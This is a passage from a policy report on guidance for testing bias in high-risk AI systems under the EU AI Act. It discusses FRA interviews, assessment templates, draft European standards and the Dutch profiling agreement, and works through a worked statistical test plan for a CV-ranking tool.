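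The pymetrics case is the strongest evidence against relying on self-assessment alone. The company knew its system well, tried to reduce bias and published its results, but its analysis missed gaps that affected a quarter of applications from Black applicants. Many organisations are less capable or less willing than pymetrics, which strengthens FRA's case for combining self-assessment with well-resourced independent oversight.

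New York's experience suggests, however, that creating an oversight body is not enough. The city had an enforcement agency and technical experts it could have consulted, but the agency found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17. In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, and Napolitano points out that the people affected will have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness the provider chose or how much bias it considers acceptable.

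Independent researchers could do some of the checking if they had access to the data. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but it does not cover the private hiring systems that employers buy.

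## What would practical guidance on bias detection contain?

Most providers of high-risk AI in the EU will assess their own systems, so the quality of these assessments depends heavily on the instructions their testers follow. Many of the people FRA interviewed had no instructions they could use.

### What FRA's interviewees asked for

People who work on recruitment software made most of the requests for help with detecting bias. One provider told FRA it would be useful to agree on a clear module setting out what a bias test should involve. It was also unclear what "bias measuring" and "bias mitigation" mean in practice, because so many methods exist. One deployer had learned to pick a metric it could easily explain to non-technical colleagues, but added that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

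Interviewees in other fields wanted help with the wider assessment of fundamental rights. A deployer in migration asked for a checklist of risks it might overlook. A deployer in education said it had to "invent" its own guidelines, and another suggested that the EU offer an AI service that interviews the people who assess a system. Several people in education wanted training. A deployer in asylum wanted something practical, "not something halfway vague like 'confirmation bias is bad'".

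Not every interviewee wanted more guidance documents. One whose organisation both develops and uses AI for public benefits said it was "drowning in all the well-meaning guidelines". Interviewees in law enforcement disagreed about whether they needed to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

These complaints are compatible, because a benefits office can have many documents on responsible AI and still not know which groups to compare or how many cases it needs. One way to judge guidance is to imagine two competent testers following it separately on the same system. If they could easily choose different groups and metrics and reach opposite verdicts, the guidance has left the hardest decisions to them.

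Two of FRA's formal opinions respond to these requests. In opinion 4, FRA recommends that guidance always cover privacy, non-discrimination and access to effective remedies, and that it be tailored to each high-risk area with practical examples. In opinion 6, FRA urges the Commission and Member States to fund studies that show which risks arise and which countermeasures work, and singles out bias testing as a method that needs further development. Such studies would help in writing the practical examples, because nobody can write a good example of an effective correction without evidence that it works.

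### Templates for assessing rights

FRA's own method has four steps. An organisation describes the system and its purpose, identifies the people it may affect, and assesses and reduces the harm to their rights. Finally, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, and whether it could reach the same goal without AI. On discrimination, FRA recommends justifying or mitigating any difference in treatment that the organisation cannot rule out, and testing whether the mitigation works.

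FRA offers these steps as a starting point, and they would improve on the informal discussions that many interviewees described. But they don't specify a metric, sample size or limit. Two benefits offices could follow them, one comparing selection rates and the other error rates, and only one might find a problem.

Similar templates already exist. The Dutch government has published an assessment of fundamental rights and algorithms, the Catalan data protection authority has a model with worked cases, and the Council of Europe adopted a method in 2024. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through an assessment in five phases. These templates help a team decide what could go wrong and whom to consult, but a team that lists ethnic bias as a risk still needs a way to measure it.

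The design of a template can also hide risks. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a note that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research department. Under Mantelero's method, applicants for EU research funding rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. They are not allowed to average the ratings, so good data security cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. Mantelero also warns that data protection assessments tend to neglect other rights. This is a reason to be cautious about the asylum provider's request to FRA for a template similar to a data protection assessment.

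Deployers that must do an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act will have to use an official questionnaire. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, published a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems. The final version will also be available as an online tool. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, which requires no statistical test. Trying the draft on real systems could show whether deployers who complete it can explain how they would detect bias or can only state that bias is a risk.

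The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on high-risk systems, but these are meant to help providers decide whether a system is high-risk. However well written, they would not tell a provider how to test the system.

### Technical documents on bias

The US guide by Schwartz and colleagues sorts biases into systemic, statistical and human. It helps readers work out where a bias may come from, but leaves them to choose the metric and limit.

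The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover measurement in more detail. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, explains that their technical report TR 24027 defines 23 types of bias and describes ways to assess and treat them. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) includes equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, under their technical names. The chapter on assessment is about four pages long. A tester can look up a metric in the report, but it describes several and does not settle which one a CV-ranking tool has to satisfy.

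A companion document, TS 12791, covers how to treat unwanted bias in systems that classify people or predict a number. The European body CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years (CEN-CENELEC, *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024*, 2024). Unless CEN extends or converts it, it will expire shortly before the AI Act's main testing duties begin.

Ceccon and colleagues proposed a "data bias profile" in 2025. A developer would record separate warning signs for underrepresentation, prejudiced labels and proxies, rather than give a dataset one score. In their case study on common research datasets, the profile helped predict the risk of discriminatory results and whether a correction would help. This could save a provider from collecting more data when the labels are the problem. But the researchers present the profile as a first version, and an employer's records are likely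 to be messier than research datasets.

### The Dutch agreement on profiling

The Netherlands has the clearest example of guidance that tells a tester what to do. In June 2026 the standards body NEN published a voluntary agreement on algorithms that public bodies use to profile citizens, such as those used to select people for fraud checks. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes the agreement as a 65-page document that works broadly as a checklist. Thirty-five organisations helped write it, including the tax authority, universities and civil society groups. The agreement also covers simple rule-based systems that may fall outside the AI Act.

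Under the agreement's minimum requirement, if 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly 10% of the people the algorithm selects should have one too. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or change its approach. Testers who follow this rule will at least start from the same metric.

Testers could still disagree about the right comparison. Suppose 10% of a town's residents have a migration background, but 25% of its benefit claimants do. If the town picks 1,000 claimants for checks at random, about 250 of them will have a migration background. That looks like severe bias when compared with all residents, but there is none when compared with claimants. The comparison with residents may be a fair reason to ask why the town checks benefit claimants so often, but only the comparison with claimants tests the algorithm.

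### What the draft European standard requires

Providers of high-risk systems will probably rely most on prEN 18283, the draft European standard on bias that CEN and CENELEC are developing at the Commission's request. Following it is voluntary, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) links the draft to Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which require providers to look for biases in data and deal with them. The presumption does not extend to equality law, so a rejected applicant could still win a discrimination case against an employer whose vendor followed the standard.

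National standards bodies opened the draft bias standard for comment in October 2026. In the Netherlands the deadline was 24 November, according to NEN's *Draft standards open for comments*, and anyone with a free account could read the text. The final version may arrive only shortly before providers' duties begin on 2 December 2027. The comment period for the first AI Act standard, on quality management, closed at the beginning of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and the Commission cited that standard in October. If the bias standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it about three months before the duties begin.

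According to Napolitano, the draft requires the provider first to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is longer than the six characteristics in the main equality directives and includes language, social origin and property. A provider of video interview software would therefore have to consider people with strong regional accents, whom a test limited to the six characteristics could miss.

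For each risk, the provider then chooses a metric and justifies the choice. According to the draft, a system cannot satisfy every metric at once. One product may need several metrics, for example if a benefits office uses it both to flag possible fraud and to find people who are missing out on support.

The provider must also set its tolerances, meaning the largest errors it will accept, before it tests the system, as Article 9 of the Act already requires, but it can still choose generous ones. Similarly, the companion draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, according to the British standards body BSI.

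Under the draft, the provider has to show that the system is acceptable, whereas a conventional test presumes that it is unless the results show otherwise. This could change many verdicts. Suppose a tool shortlists 80 of 100 qualified men and 74 of 100 qualified women. The gap of six percentage points is not statistically significant, so a conventional test would find no bias. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of women to 18 points in favour of men. A provider with a tolerance of 5 points has therefore not shown that the gap is within it, and the tool fails. Because small tests rarely find a significant gap, the conventional approach gives providers a reason to keep tests small. The draft gives them a reason to test more people.

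The groups, metrics, tolerances and results go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The bias profile is broader than the data bias profile that Ceccon and colleagues proposed, because it also covers what the system does.

The draft makes tests of the data and the system's output mandatory but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For a CV-ranking tool, the output is the ranking, and the outcome is who gets the job. A provider has a good reason not to test outcomes, because its customers hold the records and may refuse to share them. But testing the output cannot show how recruiters use the ranking. Deployers would have to test that themselves, and the draft questionnaire from the AI Office gives the Commission an opportunity to tell them to do it.

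In its scope, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the document covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read narrowly, this would let a provider and deployer ignore a bias that suits them both. That reading is probably wrong, because the scope uses the word "includes" and providers must start from the Charter's list of groups. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding to the scope any bias that the law forbids, whether or not the companies want it.

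Two testers who follow the draft may still choose different metrics and tolerances, but they will have to write down their reasons, which an authority can then compare. That is considerably better than a test whose limits nobody recorded, though less than the recruitment provider asked FRA for.

### A test plan for a CV-ranking tool

Suppose the supermarket chain wants to buy a CV-ranking tool to fill jobs in its Dutch shops. It could agree on this plan with the vendor before signing the contract.

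| Step | Plan | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Compare women with men, applicants aged 50 or over with younger ones, and women aged 50 or over with everyone else. Also test Turkish and Moroccan names, and disability | Chain, after asking the vendor about known risks |
| Data | Last year's applications, pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and paid volunteers with disabilities | Chain; the vendor provides access to the tool |
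| Metric | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists; for names, the gap in shortlisting between paired CVs | Chain |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points for qualified applicants and 2 for names | Chain, before anyone sees a result |
| Sample size | About 1,350 qualified people in each group and 2,400 pairs of CVs | Chain; the vendor can pool data from similar jobs if there are too few |
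| Decision rule | The tool passes a comparison only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the tolerance in both directions | Chain |
| Correction | Change the model, its target or its inputs | Mostly the vendor |
| Retest | Repeat every comparison on applications that played no part in the first test | Both |
| Record | Keep the plan, the tool's version, all results and the reasons for each decision | Both |

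The chain runs the tool on last year's applications because nobody can lose a job through a test on old records. Recruiters judge who was qualified without seeing applicants' names, sex or age. If half the applicants are qualified, the chain needs about 5,600 applications to find 1,400 qualified women and 1,400 qualified men. At three minutes each, that takes 280 hours, or seven weeks of one recruiter's time. A second recruiter should assess some of the same applications to check whether the two agree.

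A random sample would contain too few older people. If 15% of applicants are 50 or over, the sample will include only about 420 qualified applicants in that age group, and even a tool with no age gap would pass only about three times in ten. The chain therefore has to add applications from older people. It should also decide in advance how many more applications it will assess if a result is inconclusive, because a tester who keeps adding data until the tool passes will eventually approve some bad tools.

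The 5-point tolerance is a judgement with no legal status. It is easier to discuss as a number of people. If 2,000 qualified women apply each year, a 5-point gap means that the tool passes over 100 more of them than it would if it selected them at the same rate as qualified men. A manager who finds that unacceptable can choose a smaller tolerance, but the test will then need a much larger sample. The tolerance for names is stricter because no difference in qualifications can explain a gap between paired CVs.

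Suppose the tool shortlists 1,134 of the 1,400 qualified men (81%) and 1,036 of the 1,400 qualified women (74%). The difference is 7 points, with an interval from about 4 to 10, so the tool fails. The chain finds that many of the qualified women the tool rejected have a career gap of more than a year. The vendor removes career gaps from the model's inputs for all applicants, which avoids using anyone's sex in an individual decision.

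On a new sample of the same size, the tool shortlists 1,134 qualified men and 1,113 qualified women (79.5%). The interval now runs from 1.4 points in favour of women to 4.4 points in favour of men, so the tool passes this comparison. The chain still cannot use the tool if the gap for older applicants has grown beyond the limit. If the tool shortlists far fewer women overall, the chain must still justify its definition of "qualified".

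The names test covers only direct reactions to a name. To look for indirect disadvantage by ethnicity, the chain would need to ask applicants their ethnicity, which it could do under the conditions in Article 4a if no other method works. For disability, a handful of volunteers is too few to support a statistical conclusion, so the chain would instead need to fix each barrier they find or offer another way to apply.

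Once the tool is in use, the chain compares the groups' shortlisting and hiring rates every three months. The draft standard recommends this outcome testing but does not require it, and only the chain has the data to do it. A change in the rates or a new version of the tool would be a reason to repeat the full test.

The vendor has to do the work that requires access to the model. It should check the training data, look for proxies and report results for each group at several cut-offs. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates and correct failures by a deadline, and should let the chain leave if the vendor cannot do so. The chain can get these terms far more easily before it has paid. A single shop with 60 applicants a year could not carry out this plan and would depend on the vendor's results for similar jobs, plus a paired test of its own.

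### Should guidance set fixed limits?

A fixed limit, such as a maximum gap of 5 points, would give small organisations the certainty that several interviewees wanted. An inspector could enforce it without judging a long justification, and customers could compare products. It would also create a clear duty to act. The British police had no limit on the gap in wrong matches, which made it easier for them to lower the cut-off again.

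A fixed limit on the gap in error rates between groups is hard to set because the same gap can do very different amounts of harm. If a system wrongly flags one group one percentage point more often than another, this affects five extra people in a group of 500 and 10,000 in a group of a million. A wrongful arrest is also much more serious than a needless letter, so a limit low enough for arrests would be pointlessly strict for letters. Vendors came to treat the American four-fifths rule, a rough first check, as the whole test, and other fixed limits could be misused in the same way.

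Letting providers choose their own tests and justify the choice avoids these problems, but it gives providers, who want to sell their products, a great deal of control over how those products are tested. Authorities would need enough expertise to reject poor justifications, and many are already short of staff.

The Dutch profiling agreement suggests a workable compromise, in which everyone starts from the same metric and must explain any deviation. European guidance could likewise set a default metric and a default tolerance for each common use. A provider could depart from either if it gave its reasons before testing. Small providers would know what to do, and authorities could concentrate on the exceptions.

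### One general standard or guidance for each sector?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). A vendor that sells similar ranking software to employers, universities and banks would then need one procedure instead of three. General standards also take fewer experts to write, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) reports that Commission officials blamed delays in the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Readers who already have too many guidelines would not welcome a separate set for each sector.

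But a general procedure cannot determine what counts as harm. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) points out that rules for banks and insurers often protect customers by having the company refuse to lend or sell to them, whereas the AI Act puts more emphasis on the danger of excluding people. A low approval rate for one group could therefore mean that a bank is protecting people from debts they cannot repay, or that it is discriminating against them. A tester needs to understand lending well to tell the difference. The deployer that suspected that its reading tool underrated children who speak another language at home needed similar knowledge of its own field.

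FRA's opinion 4 combines the two approaches, with the same core questions for every area and examples for each one. For bias tests, the general part could cover sample sizes, confidence intervals and records, because the statistics are the same in a bank and a school. A few pages for each sector could list the usual groups, the default metric and the testing mistakes common in that field.

### Who should see the results?

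Under the draft standard, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. This confidentiality encourages staff to be frank, protects the provider's legitimate interest in its model, and prevents applicants from learning exactly which words the tool rewards and adding them to their CVs.

Napolitano objects that people cannot contest what they cannot see. She points out that the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, reached the EU's Court of Justice only because someone who had been refused credit challenged the decision. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU makes a similar argument about the assessments that deployers must carry out. Its *A call for active and impactful participation in Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) criticises the lack of procedural safeguards in Article 27 and calls for effective transparency.

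Most arguments for secrecy apply to the model and internal discussions rather than to test results. Knowing that a CV-ranking tool shortlists 81% of qualified men and 79.5% of qualified women would not help anyone cheat it. A sensible rule would be to publish the groups, metric, tolerance, sample sizes and results, and keep the code, personal data and working notes confidential. New York's experience suggests that the results should go into a central public register, because employers there could decide for themselves that they had nothing to publish. In policing and asylum, where the AI Act keeps much more from the public, at least equality bodies should receive the full profile without having to ask.

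### Who should decide what is fair?

*Standardised bias?* points out that the AI Act sets out principles on bias and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. This is practical because legislators cannot rewrite a law whenever a testing method improves, and committees of engineers know which requirements a company can meet. The Dutch agreement also shows that a standards body can involve lawyers, ethicists and civil society groups.

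The objection is that fairness is a political question and the public has little control over these committees. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the organisation argued that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, the Ombudsman nevertheless called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

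In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission explained that it reviews each harmonised standard and cites it only if the assessment is positive, so a public authority has the final say on citation. The Commission can also issue its own "common specifications" in some circumstances. The European Ombudsman had asked whether it would use them to replace a deficient standard, and whether it has the expertise to review the standards.

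In its draft on bias, the committee largely declined to decide what is fair. It wrote a procedure and left each provider to choose the metric and tolerance. Critics who want elected institutions to make that choice should therefore worry at least as much about companies as about engineers. A good division of labour would leave the statistical methods to the standards bodies and have public authorities set the default metrics and tolerances, after consulting equality bodies and the groups concerned. The authorities would have to defend their choices in public.

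### What no guidance can yet supply

Guidance can be much more definite about how to find a gap than about how to close it. FRA found a general lack of examples and evidence of effective mitigation for providers and deployers to learn from. The best-documented corrections are laboratory results, such as the new target for the hospital tool, or single projects, such as Amsterdam's. A benefits office cannot tell from these which correction is most likely to work on its own data, or whether the improvement will last when the applicants change.

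Knowledge about human oversight has a similar gap. Oversight reduces bias in some settings but not in others, and guidance writers would need to know which working methods explain the difference, for example whether reviewers catch more errors if they form their own opinion before they see the score. Tolerances also lack a basis in evidence. Nobody has established that a 5-point gap in shortlisting is tolerable and an 8-point gap is not, so the chain bases the number in its plan on judgement and on what it has the resources to measure.

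Organisations could produce some of this evidence while they work. The supermarket chain could introduce a corrected tool in a randomly chosen half of its shops and keep its old procedure in the rest. After a year, it could compare whom the two groups hired. A benefits office could randomly vary whether reviewers see the score first. Interviewees in public benefits told FRA that testing requires a long evaluation period in which users know that they are taking part.

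The bias profiles could become a much larger source of evidence. If authorities collected thousands of them, with results before and after each correction, researchers could see which corrections tend to work for which kinds of system, and which ones harm another group. This would require a common format, a duty to report failed corrections as well as successful ones, and data on outcomes, which the draft standard leaves optional.
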